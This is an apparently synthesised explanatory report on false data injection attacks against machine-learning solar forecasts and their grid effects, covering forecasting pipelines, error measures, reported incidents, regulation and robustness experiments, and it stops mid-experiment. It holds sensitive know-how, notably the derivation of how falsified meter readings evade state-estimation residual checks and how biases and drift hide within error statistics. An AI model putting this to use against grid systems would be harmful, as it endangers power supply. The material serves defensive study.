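# False data injection attacks on AI-based solar forecasting and their effects on grid operation

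## How solar forecasts are made and what grid operators do with them

A solar forecast is an estimate of how much electricity solar panels will produce over the coming minutes, hours or days. Grid operators, the organisations that keep supply and demand on a power system equal from second to second, use these forecasts to choose which power stations to run and how much spare capacity to keep ready. Machine-learning models now produce many of the forecasts, and their accuracy depends on their input data. In a false data injection attack, an attacker replaces measurements or other input data with false but plausible values. The forecast is then too high or too low, so the operator plans for the wrong amount of solar power.

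Photovoltaic (PV) power, the electricity from solar panels, met more than 10% of world electricity demand for the first time in 2024, according to Khan, Bakht and colleagues (2026) in *Explainable AI for Solar PV Power Forecasting*. Its output depends on sunlight and cloud cover rather than on demand, so the rest of the power system has to adjust to it.

### From the sensor to the model

Solar forecasting starts with measurements at the plant. Inverters convert the panels' direct current into the grid's alternating current, and they or a nearby meter record how much power the plant delivers. Many plants also measure panel temperature and irradiance, which is the solar power reaching a surface, in watts per square metre. The power record supplies the values that the forecasting model learns to predict, and at short range it is also one of the best predictors. For two small American PV systems,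 Danner and de Meer (2026), in *Two-Stage Photovoltaic Forecasting*, found a correlation of 0.91 between one hour's output and the previous hour's, as high as the correlation between output and irradiance in the same hour.

Plant sensors register a cloud only once it has arrived. Sky cameras extend the view by some minutes: a fish-eye lens pointed upwards records where the clouds are and how they move, with less delay than a weather satellite, as *SPIRIT* (2025), a paper on forecasting irradiance, explains. Geostationary satellites photograph whole cloud fields every 5 to 15 minutes, which helps for the next few hours. Beyond about six hours most of the accuracy comes from numerical weather prediction, meaning weather forecasts computed from physical models of the atmosphere. Khan and colleagues match inputs to the forecast horizon (how far ahead the forecast looks) roughly like this:

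| Forecast horizon | Inputs that matter most | Decisions that depend on it |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds to 1 hour | Sky cameras, on-site sensors, recent output | Coping with sudden ramps, running batteries, inverter settings |
| 1 to 6 hours | Satellite cloud motion, recent output, weather predictions | Trading within the day, scheduling reserves |
| 24 to 48 hours | Weather predictions | Market bids, choosing which stations to switch on |

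All these streams then have to go into a data store, with timestamps on a common clock and compatible units. This step is about as important as the modelling. Khan and colleagues built a day-ahead forecast for a 16-kilowatt plant in Porto from public data that had 1,069 hours of missing output and 267 values of total cloud cover outside the possible range of 0 to 1, the largest being 31.7. A simple range check catches a cloud fraction of 31.7 but not a 0.3 that should have been 0.8.

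Errors in plant data can bias a solar forecast even when nobody has tampered with the data. In *Solar Uncertainty Management and Mitigation for Exceptional Reliability in Grid Operations (SUMMER-GO)*, Jascourt, Doubleday and colleagues (2023) evaluated forecasts for the Texas grid and found that one plant had not reported reductions in its available capacity. Forecasts that took the reported status as correct were biased. A statistical method that adjusted the forecast to the plant's actual record removed the bias and had a much lower error.

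### How large the errors are

The usual measure of forecast error is the root mean square error (RMSE), which is the square root of the average squared difference between forecast and measured power in each hour. Suppose a 100 MW plant has forecasts of 40, 60, 70 and 50 MW for four hours, and then delivers 38, 62, 72 and 40 MW. The errors are +2, −2, −2 and +10 MW. Their average size, the mean absolute error, is 4 MW. Their squares are 4, 4, 4 and 100, with an average of 28, so the RMSE is √28, or about 5.3 MW. Four errors of 4 MW each would have given the same mean absolute error but an RMSE of only 4 MW. The RMSE is higher here because squaring gives most of the weight to the single large error, and large errors are the ones that cause problems in running a grid.

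Dividing the RMSE by the plant's capacity gives the normalised error, nRMSE, which here is 5.3%. Chen, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *Robustness of Deep Learning Models for PV Power Forecasting*, instead divide by average output, which is 53 MW in the example, so the same four misses give an error of 10%. Percentages from different papers are therefore comparable only if they use the same denominator. Neither version shows the direction of the error. The misses above average +2 MW, an over-forecast, and over-forecasts cause quite different problems for an operator than under-forecasts do.

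For the Porto plant, the best models reached an nRMSE of 11.6% over a full year of daytime hours, compared with 22.7% for a reference forecast that assumed the cloudiness of 48 hours earlier. Most of that improvement came from a single input, the predicted irradiance. A straight-line fit to that input alone achieved 14.1%.

Danner and de Meer reached a similar conclusion with a different method. They trained a model of each plant on satellite weather observations, then replaced the observations with real weather forecasts. The mean absolute error rose by 11% at one plant and by 68% at the other. Two plants are too few to generalize about the size of the effect, but an increase is expected because errors in the predicted weather carry over into the predicted power.

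### The models

Three families of model recur in the experiments on false data.

*Boosted trees* are built from decision trees, each of which predicts a number by applying a series of yes-or-no tests to the inputs, such as whether the predicted irradiance is above 400 watts per square metre. The training program adds trees one at a time and fits each to the remaining errors of the earlier ones. XGBoost and LightGBM are the common implementations. Boosted trees train quickly and do well on tables of weather data, but they cannot extrapolate beyond the range of their training data.

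*Recurrent networks* process a sequence one time step at a time and carry an internal memory forward. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) and the gated recurrent unit (GRU) are variants with adjustable gates that control how much of the memory they keep at each step.

*Transformers* process the whole sequence at once. A mechanism called attention computes how much weight to give each time step when processing the others, so data from three days ago can influence the forecast as directly as data from the last hour.

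The model families also differ in how they take in data. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, every model used data from the past 72 hours and the weather forecast for the next 24. The neural networks received the full sequence and returned all 24 hourly values together. LightGBM, a boosted-tree method, needed 24 separate models, one per hour ahead. Each model used summaries such as the output 1, 2 and 24 hours earlier and averages over the last 3, 6 and 24 hours. A single false reading therefore enters a boosted-tree model through a few summary columns, whereas a neural network receives it as one step in a long series.

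In the Porto study, the choice of inputs affected forecast accuracy more than the choice among the best models. The seven best models, which included boosted trees and a neural network, had errors within 0.21 percentage points of one another, while a richer set of inputs cut the tree models' error by about 2.8 points. The inputs are therefore the first place to look for ways a solar forecast can fail.

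### A forecast in daily use: Great Britain

Britain's grid operator, the National Energy System Operator (NESO), has documented in unusual detail how it makes and uses solar forecasts. NESO's *Solar PV Nowcasting* (2026) is the closing report on a nearly four-year project with the non-profit developer Open Climate Fix. The system collects weather predictions from the national weather service, satellite images from the European agency EUMETSAT, live output from individual PV systems, and estimates of solar output for each region of the grid, and stores them in a commercial cloud. A neural network called PVNet produces the forecast for the first six hours ahead, a boosted-tree model covers eight to 36 hours ahead, and the system blends the two in between. The forecast has been on one of the large screens in the control room for more than two years, and engineers consult it daily. In November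 2025, Open Climate Fix's *National Energy System Operator adopts AI solar forecasting to save £30m* (2025) announced that the operator had fully integrated the tool, "from day-ahead scheduling to real-time control".

The developer advertises forecasts 2.8 times more accurate than the operator's earlier ones. That ratio matches an early comparison in NESO's report for forecasts up to two hours ahead, where the mean absolute error was 650 MW for the operator's 2021 model and 233 MW for the new one. According to the report, the new model's errors at a later stage of the project were 38% and 39% lower than those of the other forecasts the operator used. The improvement on the worst days may matter more. The older forecast missed by a gigawatt on 23% of days, and the new one still did so on 5%, even with data that had not been tampered with.

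### What operators decide with the forecast

A grid operator schedules other power stations to meet the demand it expects solar to leave uncovered. If it expects demand of 30 GW at noon tomorrow and 8 GW of solar, other sources have to supply 22 GW. Many large thermal stations need hours to start, so the decision about which ones will run, called unit commitment, has to be made the day before. California's grid operator, CAISO, uses optimisation to find the schedule with the lowest total cost of starting stations, keeping them at minimum output, buying energy and buying reserves, within the limits of the network (CAISO, *Resource Performance Expectations*, 2026).

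CAISO (2023) reported that it buys forecasts for every large wind and solar plant from two companies. The plants send live readings of output and weather, and each company returns hourly day-ahead forecasts, updated at 5:30 and 8:45 a.m. the day before delivery. For the delivery day itself, each company also provides a forecast of the next eight hours, updated every five minutes.

Operators use the short-term forecast for economic dispatch, which sets the output of the stations already running so that they meet demand at least cost. California's operator repeats the calculation every five minutes, and every fifteen minutes it can also start or stop units that respond quickly. A solar farm may normally produce whatever the sun allows, and it gets an instruction only when the dispatch sets its output below its forecast. Otherwise, the dispatch assumes that the farm will produce the forecast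 amount. The next run can correct a forecast error within minutes, but after an error in the day-ahead forecast, a station that needs twelve hours' notice may not be started in time.

Operating reserve is spare capacity that the operator keeps ready for forecast errors and failures. Some of it follows automatic signals, which California's operator sends every four seconds, and some has to deliver within ten minutes of a call. Operators also use forecasts to decide how much reserve to hold. California sizes one class, its imbalance reserves, from the next day's forecast and the past uncertainty of its demand, solar and wind forecasts. In Britain, NESO (2024) described machine-learning models that set reserve at 8 and 11 o'clock on the day before and again six hours ahead, with solar data among their inputs. *Dynamic Reserve* (2026) describes a similar scheme developed by MISO, an operator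 in the central United States. In the Texas work by Jascourt and colleagues, the forecasts went to the operator for live use, but the evidence that adaptive reserves improve reliability came from a simulated grid resembling the Texan one.

Grid operators use a solar forecast both to plan for expected output and to decide how much reserve to hold in case the forecast is wrong. *Ultra-Short-Term Photovoltaic Ramp Forecasting via Physics-Guided Generative Sky Video Prediction* (2026), for example, takes the largest shortfall in each 16-minute window of past forecasts and sets the reserve high enough to cover a chosen share of those windows, such as 95%. It counts only over-forecasts, because these leave a gap that fast reserves must fill. An under-forecast leaves the system with more generation than it needs, which usually costs money before it threatens supply. This method assumes that future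 errors will resemble past ones, which may not be true of errors caused deliberately.

### Where the term "false data injection" comes from

The term is older than the concern about solar forecasts. It comes from state estimation, the calculation by which a control room infers the grid's voltages and flows from redundant measurements. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, whose first version appeared in 2009, worked with the standard linear model

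z = Hx + e

The control room models the meter readings as z = Hx + e, where z is the list of readings, x the unknown quantities that describe the state of the grid, and e the measurement error. The matrix H depends on the layout of the grid and the properties of its lines, and it gives the reading each meter should show for any given state. There are more readings than unknowns, so the control room computes the estimate x̂ that fits the readings best. It then calculates the residual ‖z − Hx̂‖, which measures how far the actual readings are from those expected for x̂. If the residual exceeds a threshold, the control room concludes that at least one reading is bad.

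Now let an attacker add a list of false amounts, a, to the readings. If a = Hc for some list of numbers c, the false readings are exactly what the meters would show if the grid were in the state x + c. The estimate shifts to x̂ + c, and the residual becomes

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

which is what it was before. The check raises no alarm, and the estimate is wrong by c.

For example, suppose two lines feed a town, with a meter on each line and a third on the total, and the true readings are 60, 40 and 100 MW. If an attacker raises only the first reading to 70, the readings no longer add up, and even the best fit leaves a residual of 5.8 MW. If the attacker also raises the total to 110, the false readings pass the consistency check, because it tests only whether the readings agree with each other.

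Liu and colleagues cautioned that the attacker has to know the current configuration of the grid, which changes with every outage and maintenance job, and has to alter meters that are often in protected substations. They demonstrated the attack in simulations on standard test grids, and acknowledged that experienced operators might notice something odd. The linear model is also an approximation. *VFedA* (Yan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the version for the full nonlinear equations, with h in place of H. The attacker adds h(x̂ + c) − h(x̂), which again leaves the residual unchanged.

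### Why a forecast is harder to check

In work on forecasting, "false data injection" means any deliberate falsification of a model's data. The equation a = Hc usually plays no part, because forecasting has no equivalent of the consistency check that it lets an attack evade. State estimation concerns the present, so readings from many meters can be checked against one another. A forecast of tomorrow's noon output cannot be checked against the actual output until then.

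The operator can still check the inputs, since irradiance has physical limits and neighbouring plants should roughly agree. A forecast from a second provider offers another comparison. But the operator cannot verify the forecast itself at the moment of decision. A wrong forecast is also poor evidence of an attack, because forecasts made from untampered data are often badly wrong. One of the Porto models had an nRMSE of 10.3% in clear hours and 14.6% in overcast ones. An error of ordinary size that an attacker adds on a cloudy day therefore looks like the model's usual error in such weather.

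Grid operators can eventually compare each forecast with measured output, within minutes for five-minute dispatch and after a day or more for unit commitment. An attacker who falsifies inputs week after week should therefore leave a trace in the error statistics, provided the output readings used to calculate them are accurate. A single well-timed falsification may leave no pattern.

### What the attacker knows, and when the attack happens

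The US standards agency NIST (2025) has codified the terms researchers use for attacks on machine learning. A white-box attack assumes full knowledge of the model, including its design, settings and training data. A black-box attack assumes little or no such knowledge, though the attacker may be able to submit inputs and read the outputs. Gray-box attacks lie between the two, for instance when the attacker knows the type of model but not its trained parameters. NIST calls the white-box assumptions very strong and says the main reason to study them is to test the worst case. It considers black-box attacks the most practical. A white-box result for a solar forecast is therefore better read as an estimate of the worst case than as a prediction of what an intruder would achieve.

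Attacks also differ in timing. In a training-time attack, or data poisoning, the attacker puts false values into the historical record from which the model learns, such as archived plant output. The effects last until someone cleans the record and retrains the model. In a use-time attack (NIST's term is deployment-time), the model is sound, but the attacker puts false values into its live inputs, such as this morning's sensor readings or tonight's weather file. The false values may be crude, like a sensor reading scaled up by a fifth, or they may form an adversarial perturbation, a small change that the attacker computes to make the output as wrong as possible.

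Much of this vocabulary developed around image recognition, where an altered picture succeeds if people do not notice the change. Attacks on power data face stricter constraints, as Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Vulnerability of Machine Learning Approaches Applied in IoT-based Smart Grid*. The false values must get past the operator and the existing automatic detectors, and they must obey the laws of physics. For a solar plant, this means that irradiance must be zero at night and can exceed the clear-sky value only modestly, when clouds reflect extra light onto the panels. Power readings must also fit the accompanying irradiance readings.

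## Where false data can enter the forecasting chain

To falsify a solar forecast, an attacker has to change data somewhere between the instruments and the model. Different organisations run the four main places where this could happen, and a breach at some would affect far more plants than a breach at others.

| Entry point | Who runs it | What one breach could reach |
|---|---|---|
| On-site sensors and meters | Plant owner, maintenance contractor or grid company | Usually one plant, or several that share remote access |
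| Inverter makers' cloud platforms | The manufacturer, often on rented servers | Up to hundreds of thousands of plants |
| Outside weather feeds | Weather services, satellite agencies, forecasting companies | Every plant in the forecast area |
| Stored historical data | Forecasting company, plant owner or grid operator | Every plant whose model learns from the archive |

Most public reports on solar cybersecurity concern outsiders who could switch plants off, or communication failures that stop readings from arriving. Both are serious, but false data injection is a different problem. False readings arrive on time and look normal, so an operator is less likely to notice them than a plant that has stopped reporting.

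### On-site sensors and meters

A site controller collects readings from the inverters, meters and weather instruments and sends them to the owner, the grid company and the forecasting company. An intruder with access to that controller could change the reported power, irradiance, panel temperature or available capacity. The Texas plant accidentally had the same effect on its forecasts when it failed to report its reduced capacity.

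The industry has already considered the possibility of altered readings. PV Tech's *UL, NREL unveil DERs cybersecurity report, call for industry standards* describes a joint study by UL, a product-testing company, and NREL, an American government laboratory, that ranked sensor measurements second among the routes for attacking solar plants, behind monitoring and control functions. The concern was that false measurements could disturb voltage, not that they could mislead a forecast.

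False readings from one plant can do only limited damage to a regional forecast. If a 50 MW plant reports full output when it is producing nothing, the total is wrong by 50 MW. The error is larger if the operator estimates regional output from a sample of plants. When the sampled plants make up a tenth of the region's capacity, a 10 MW error in their readings becomes an error of about 100 MW in the estimate.

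The best-documented attack on plant equipment took place in Poland on 29 December 2025. According to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, a national incident-response team, the attackers hit at least 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company and a plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. They damaged controllers in the substations that connect the farms to the 110-kilovolt grid. The distribution companies lost contact with the farms and could no longer control them remotely.

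The farms kept generating, and the national transmission operator saw no effect on system stability. CERT Polska concluded that the attackers had enough access to interrupt generation as well, but that losing all 30 farms at once would not have destabilised the Polish grid at the time. ThaiCERT's *Coordinated Cyberattacks Hit Polish Power Plants, Impacting Over 30 Sites* (2026) put the affected capacity at about 1.2 GW, or 5% of the country's total.

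The Polish case was therefore a loss of communication. A forecasting model that loses live readings can still use weather predictions, with lower accuracy at short range. Because the damaged controllers also handled the sites' remote monitoring, the same access might have let the attackers falsify readings, which would have been less visible. They also had time to do this, since they had changed settings on the local operator computers at some sites on 8 December, three weeks before the damage. But CERT Polska describes the attacks as purely destructive and reports no falsified readings.

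In August 2026 CERT Polska disclosed that the campaign had also reached a second heat and power plant. Its *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) traces that intrusion to a private mobile-data network, a route nobody had previously observed in an attack. This matters for solar farms because the Polish substations also had mobile links to the grid company.

In an earlier, milder incident in the United States, a cyberattack in March 2019 repeatedly interrupted contact between the developer sPower and some of its wind and solar sites for minutes at a time. Generation continued. This too was a loss of communication, with no sign of false readings.

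The usual protections for site equipment are individual passwords, a second login step for remote access, separate networks for separate functions, and controllers that accept only software signed by the manufacturer. CERT Polska found gaps in most of these at the affected farms. Polish distribution companies typically require farms to communicate over a simple serial link, which limited the danger by making it harder for an intruder at a farm to reach the grid company's own network. The link carries power readings, though, so a false one could still get through.

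### How many plants are visible from the internet

In October 2026 Soufian El Yadmani of the security company Modat and Bouke van Laethem of the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre presented a count of European solar and wind systems that anyone can reach from the internet. They found 7,942 solar systems. A "system" can be anything from a single panel to the software that runs a whole solar park (Loe, 2026, *Researchers find almost 8,000 European solar energy systems exposed to internet cyberattacks*), so the number cannot be converted into plants or megawatts. It is also a lower bound, since the researchers included only devices they could definitely link to commercial solar plants.

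Most of the 8,547 reachable solar and wind systems showed only a login page, but about 181 (roughly 2%) would have given an outsider full control, according to a Reuters story relayed in Компьютерное Обозрение's *Тисячі сонячних та вітряних електростанцій у Європі виявилися незахищеними для кібератак* (2026). Spain and Greece accounted for 58% of the solar systems.

An earlier survey by the security company Forescout counted about 35,000 solar devices worldwide with management pages on the internet, most of them in Europe. The two totals differ mainly because the surveys counted different things, so they can't be used to infer a trend. Both surveys measured exposure, not attacks, and neither shows how many of the systems supply data to a forecast.

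### Inverter makers' cloud platforms

Most owners of small solar systems watch their output through an app from the inverter's manufacturer. The inverter sends its readings to the manufacturer's cloud platform, which installers and the manufacturer also use to manage the device. *Dutch energy sector, we have a cloud problem*, by the Dutch volunteer security research group DIVD, notes that these platforms often run on American or Chinese infrastructure and that individual customers have little influence over the vendors.

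An intruder on the platform could change an inverter's settings or, if permissions allowed it, the production data. Falsified production data would affect a grid forecast only if the forecasting company used the platform as a source. Large plants generally have their own data link to the operator, so this risk applies mainly to rooftop systems.

In the largest recent case, Marlon Starkloff of the German security company Jakkaru found a flaw that gave access to administrator accounts on the cloud platform of Sungrow, a Chinese manufacturer. According to *Sungrow-Cloud* (Jendrischik, 2026), about 470,000 installations in Europe alone depend on the platform, including nearly 250,000 in Germany with a combined peak of 7.8 GW. An administrator could start and stop every plant in a region and install new software on the inverters. A screenshot from late August showed the European installations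 producing 17.59 GW, while continental grid operators hold reserve for a sudden loss of 3 GW.

Sungrow closed the flaw within a day and said nobody else had exploited it. The German federal cybersecurity office rated the case as critical. The case was a researcher's discovery rather than an attack, and the danger Starkloff described was control of the inverters. Anyone able to replace an inverter's software could in principle also have falsified its readings, since that software reports the output. Jendrischik does not describe anyone trying this.

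DIVD's *Sungrow's iSolarCloud MQTT lacking permissions* (2025) describes an older Sungrow flaw that let an outsider read all the data that connected devices were sending. Sungrow fixed it on 6 June 2025. Reading the data breaches privacy and could help an attacker make false values look plausible, but it does not change the forecast. The American cybersecurity agency CISA (2025) warned of other older flaws, in Sungrow's phone app and communication modules, that could let attackers read and modify sensitive information. These are the closest of the Sungrow cases to false data injection, although the warning does not specifically mention production readings.

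Two reports describe similar problems at other manufacturers, both concerning control of equipment. Jakkaru also found a flaw in small inverters from the Chinese company APsystems. pv magazine's *AI-enabled hacks expose remote shutdown risk in microinverters* (2026) reports that about 100,000 vulnerable devices were accessible online and that an outsider could have shut them down selectively or all at once. APsystems has since fixed the flaw. Bitdefender's *60 Hurts per Second* described flaws in platforms run by Solarman and Deye that coordinate about 195 GW of solar power, a fifth of the world's total by Bitdefender's estimate.

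These platforms are so large because a few companies make most inverters. According to pv Europe, twelve manufacturers held 85% of the world market in 2023, and seven brands could each remotely control more than 10 GW.

Such concentration is dangerous for a forecast because the same error could enter the readings from many plants at once. If 10,000 rooftop systems each have an independent reading error of about 1 kW, some readings are too high and others too low, so the errors partly cancel and the total is typically off by 1 kW × √10,000 = 100 kW. If one intruder makes every reading 1 kW too high, the total is off by 10,000 kW (10 MW), a hundred times as much, even though no single reading looks any worse than before.

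European experts considered coordinated attacks on inverters in an October 2026 report. They set out three attack scenarios and warned that anyone who controlled a large number of inverters could destabilise the grid (Boero, 2026, *Des pirates pourraient éteindre des milliers de panneaux solaires à distance*). SektorCERT, a Danish cybersecurity centre for critical industries, followed with a report in November. Evertiq's *Solceller kan bli hackarnas väg in i elnätet* (2026) quotes Brian Vad Mathiesen, a professor of energy planning, who thinks a coordinated attack on enough solar systems could cause local power cuts. An attack through private solar systems is unlikely to cause a nationwide cut. Both reports again concerned control of the plants.

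Owners can do little to protect a manufacturer's platform. Jakkaru advises them, where possible, to connect their inverters to the internet only for software updates, which would also stop the inverters from sending production data. It advises manufacturers to keep the customer platform separate from the administration platform, so that a breach of one customer's account does limited damage.

### Outside weather feeds

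National weather services run numerical weather prediction models, and satellite agencies such as EUMETSAT supply satellite images. Forecasting companies download this data several times a day and extract the values for each plant or region. An intruder could change the predicted irradiance, cloud cover or temperature. The Porto study found that irradiance matters most.

A weather feed covers a whole region, so a false value in it could distort the forecast for every plant there, including plants whose own equipment is secure. If a false feed raised the forecast by 10% in a country that expected 8 GW of solar at noon, the operator would plan for 800 MW that did not exist. Falsifying the output data of a single 50 MW plant could cause only a much smaller error.

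The spread of the error would depend on where the data was changed. A change at the weather service would reach every user of the file, including other forecasters who might notice the error. Weather services also compare incoming observations with their recent predictions and reject those that differ too much, which limits the influence of a few false weather stations. A change in the forecasting company's copy would affect only that company's customers, and comparing the copy with the published original would reveal it.

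The usual protection is an encrypted connection to a known server. A digital signature on the file is stronger because it also shows whether anyone has altered the contents after publication. Buying a forecast from a second company, as California's operator does, also helps, but it protects less if both companies rely on the same national weather model, since a false value in that model would push both forecasts in the same direction.

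Researchers have tested falsified weather feeds in simulation. None of the real incidents described here involved one.

### Stored historical data

A forecasting model learns from an archive of past output, weather and plant status. The forecasting company usually keeps this archive, though the plant owner or the grid operator may hold part of it. Much of it is stored in commercial clouds, as in NESO's project. An intruder could change old output readings, shift their timestamps or remove the notes that show when part of a plant was out of service. This would be data poisoning, and a model trained on the altered archive would keep making errors after the intruder had left.

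One altered archive can affect many plants if the forecasting company trains a single model on all of them. The change may also go unnoticed for a long time. Archives like the one from Porto have many gaps and impossible values without any tampering, so a few odd entries would not stand out.

The Polish attack included an attempt on stored data, although not on a forecasting archive. At the heat and power plant described in its first report, CERT Polska found suspicious activity from March to July 2025, including the theft of login data, and again late in the year. It could not fully confirm that the same group was behind both periods of activity. On 29 December the attackers tried to destroy the data on the company's computers, but security software blocked them. They wanted to erase records, not falsify them, but an intruder who stays in a network for months has enough time to alter an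 archive gradually, with no missing files to trigger an alarm.

Backups protect an archive against deletion but do less against slow falsification, since each new backup also preserves the false values. To guard against falsification, a company needs a log of who changed what, old copies that nobody can overwrite, and an independent record for comparison. Many plants have such a record in the meter readings used for billing, which the plant owner cannot normally edit.

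None of the incidents and flaws described here involved a deliberately falsified solar forecast. They concerned control, loss of communication, or access to data or its destruction. The power cuts in Ukraine described in SEIA's *Cybersecurity Priorities for America's Solar & Storage Industry* also came from direct attacks on the grid. In December 2015, attackers hit three distribution networks and more than 230,000 customers lost power. The lack of such a case among them is weak evidence that forecasts are safe because, unlike a broken controller or a blackout, a forecast that misses by a few hundred megawatts on a cloudy day usually does not prompt an investigation.

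### What the rules cover

The main European law is NIS2, a directive on the cybersecurity of important organisations, including electricity producers, grid companies and firms that combine many small plants for the market. It does not mention solar forecasts, but it requires these organisations to manage the risks to their computer systems, and its definition of security includes the integrity and authenticity of the data that the systems store, process or transmit. This general duty therefore covers forecast data at a grid operator, as well as the archive.

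The position of outside suppliers under the NIS2 directive is less clear. Forecasting companies are not on its list of energy businesses, although large cloud providers are listed under digital infrastructure. A grid operator has to consider the security of its direct suppliers, so it may have to impose requirements on a forecasting company by contract. The introduction to Sadot's *What solar asset owners need to know about cybersecurity and NIS2 compliance* (2026) says the directive's new enforcement powers could bankrupt a company that does not comply.

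NIS2 generally exempts businesses with fewer than 50 staff and an annual turnover of no more than €10 million, and it imposes no duties on households with rooftop panels. Danish rules on preparedness and cybersecurity apply to companies that handle more than 25 MW, as Evertiq reports, which leaves out many smaller installations. In Germany, the thresholds apply to each plant separately, according to Jendrischik. A quarter of a million small systems on one cloud platform can therefore all fall below the limit, even though their combined capacity equals that of several large power stations. The German regulator expects its NIS2 rules for the energy sector to take effect in 2027 at the earliest.

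The evidence is mixed on whether small plants are more vulnerable. In PV Tech's *How cybersecurity is becoming crucial in solar’s digital age*, Marek Seeger of the inverter maker SMA argues that small and medium systems are more at risk because professionals usually look after plants above 1 MW. Jørgen Christensen of the trade association Green Power Denmark likewise says that the attackers in Poland exploited smaller installations. But the Polish farms had their own substations on the 110-kilovolt grid, and ThaiCERT's estimate works out at an average of about 40 MW per site, which is above the Danish threshold. Size limits may leave out many vulnerable plants, but plants above the limit are not necessarily well protected.

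Manufacturers' platforms are a separate security gap. pv Europe notes that many manufacturers, installers and service companies with remote access to small solar systems face no binding cybersecurity requirements. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for digital products, but it does not list inverters among the "important" or "critical" products that face stricter checks. Swissolar's *Stromnetz und Cybersicherheit*, a Swiss industry paper, supports binding standards for inverters, manufacturers' clouds and remote maintenance.

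S&P Global's *EU PV, storage inverter funding ban could reflect shift toward clean energy* (2026) reports that European Commission guidance from April 2026 bars EU-funded projects from using certain Chinese-made inverters. The ban may reduce the risk of remote control by a manufacturer, but it does not verify the readings from the inverters that projects use instead or the weather data that go into the same forecast.

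In the United States, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets the mandatory standards. The solar industry association SEIA (2026) describes major changes under way to bring more solar and other inverter-based plants under these standards. NERC's new registration category covers plants of at least 20 megavolt-amperes (roughly 20 MW) connected at 60 kilovolts or more. Rooftop systems and many small commercial plants are far below that size.

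The American standards are also poorly suited to protecting forecasts. They focus on equipment whose failure or misuse could harm the grid within 15 minutes. Live readings that feed a five-minute dispatch could plausibly meet that test. A false day-ahead forecast might not cause a shortage until the following afternoon, so the computers that produce it could fall outside the strictest requirements even when a large grid operator depends on them.

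## How forecasting models respond to random and biased false readings

An attacker who can change sensor readings or weather files can make a solar forecast worse without knowing anything about the forecasting model. The simplest attacks shift the readings, add noise to them or replace them with old ones. The damage from these attacks depends mainly on whether the errors cancel out and on what true data the model still receives. Knowing the model lets an attacker compute much smaller changes that do as much damage.

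### Which false readings average out

A false reading equals x + a, where x is the true value and a is the amount the attacker adds. With *zero-mean noise*, a is random and averages zero. If an irradiance sensor reports every five minutes and the attacker adds independent errors with a typical size (standard deviation) of 100 watts per square metre, the average of n such errors has a typical size of 100/√n. The hourly mean of 12 readings is therefore typically off by only about 29 watts per square metre. Averaging the data into hourly values, a routine step in many forecasting systems, removes most of the added error.

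Averaging cancels less of the error when consecutive errors are similar. Danner and de Meer measured a correlation of 0.58 between errors in consecutive hours of American irradiance forecasts. If that correlation shrinks by the same factor with each additional hour between errors, twelve hourly errors with a typical size of 100 have an average with a typical size of about 52, compared with 29 if the errors were independent.

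Zero-mean noise can also bias the forecast, because a solar plant's output has upper and lower limits. Suppose a 50 MW plant reaches full output at an irradiance of 1,000 watts per square metre. If the true irradiance is 1,000 and the false readings alternate between 800 and 1,200, an accurate model alternates between forecasts of 40 MW and 50 MW, since the plant cannot deliver more than 50. The average forecast is 45 MW, which is 5 MW too low. Around sunrise the bias is upward, because output cannot fall below zero.

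A *constant bias* adds the same amount to every reading, and averaging does not reduce it. It barely shows in the RMSE because the squared RMSE is the sum of the squared bias and the squared spread of the errors around it. The best Porto model has an nRMSE of 11.6%. If its errors averaged zero and an attacker raised every forecast by 5% of capacity, the nRMSE would become √(11.6² + 5²), or 12.6%. That is an increase of one percentage point, but an operator with 10 GW of panels would expect 500 MW too much in every daylight hour. The average signed error would reveal the shift much sooner.

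*Drift* is a bias that grows over time. An attacker who adds one more watt per square metre each day shifts the readings by about 30 after a month and 90 after three. Within a single day, drift acts like a constant bias. It also resembles the gradual changes that occur as sensors lose calibration and panels collect dirt. Khan and colleagues recommend retraining a model when its inputs or errors start to drift. This is sensible when panels are dirty, but when a sensor's readings are falsified, retraining would fit the model to the false data.

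In a *replay*, the attacker sends genuine readings from an earlier time. Each value is physically possible, and the readings are consistent with one another if the attacker replays them together. The error comes from the difference between the earlier weather and the current weather. It averages roughly zero over many randomly chosen days, but tends to keep the same sign within one day. For example, replaying a sunny day's readings on an overcast day makes the forecast too high from morning to evening. An attacker who always replays sunny days creates a lasting bias.

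The Porto study did not test replay, but its reference forecast reused the cloudiness of two days earlier, so its nRMSE of 22.7% gives a rough idea of the error replay could cause. A forecast that assumed a cloudless sky every day had an nRMSE of 20.5%. Neither forecast used any other information about the coming weather, so these errors are closer to a bad case than a typical one. Khan and colleagues also shuffled the predicted irradiance, one of a LightGBM model's 21 inputs, among the hours of the test year and left the other inputs unchanged. This raised the error for the 16 kW plant by 1.8 kW, from 11.8% of capacity to about 23%.

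Shuffling is cruder than a replay attack because it can put a noon value at dawn. Two of the untouched inputs had a correlation of 0.96 with the shuffled one, but they did not keep the forecast accurate because the model had learned to rely mostly on one of the three nearly identical inputs. Duplicate data protects a forecast only if the model gives weight to the duplicates or someone compares them before the model runs.

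Old weather data may also arrive with a label that gives its age, and a wrong label can increase forecast error more than wrong weather values. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Retrospective Study of Multiscale Power Residuals and Clear-sky-index Persistence*, tested a neural network on eight Australian solar plants and ten Belgian provinces. Replacing the weather values raised the error of its four-hour-ahead forecasts by 0.6% of capacity, while changing only the label and the related age inputs raised it by 2.1%. The network was trained with only one value of that label, so its response to any other value was essentially arbitrary.

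### Experiments with falsified sensor readings

*Analysis of False Data Injection Impact* (2021), an early comparison, tested seven types of model on a public dataset: linear regression, Gaussian process regression, k-nearest neighbours, decision trees, boosted trees, support vector regression and the multilayer perceptron, a simple neural network without memory. The multilayer perceptron gave more robust forecasts than the other six on both the regular data and the data with injected noise.

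Nguyen and Pham (2026), in *Robustness of Transformer, Long Short-Term Memory, and Light Gradient Boosting Machine Models*, trained a transformer, an LSTM and LightGBM on clean records, using about a year of five-minute data from a 50 MW plant in Dak Lak province, Vietnam. They then falsified the irradiance readings by increasing amounts during two test periods, 1 to 3 March 2023 in the dry season and 4 to 6 June in the monsoon. They chose irradiance because its correlation with output was 0.987, and because weather sensors stand in the open and are often less protected than billing meters.

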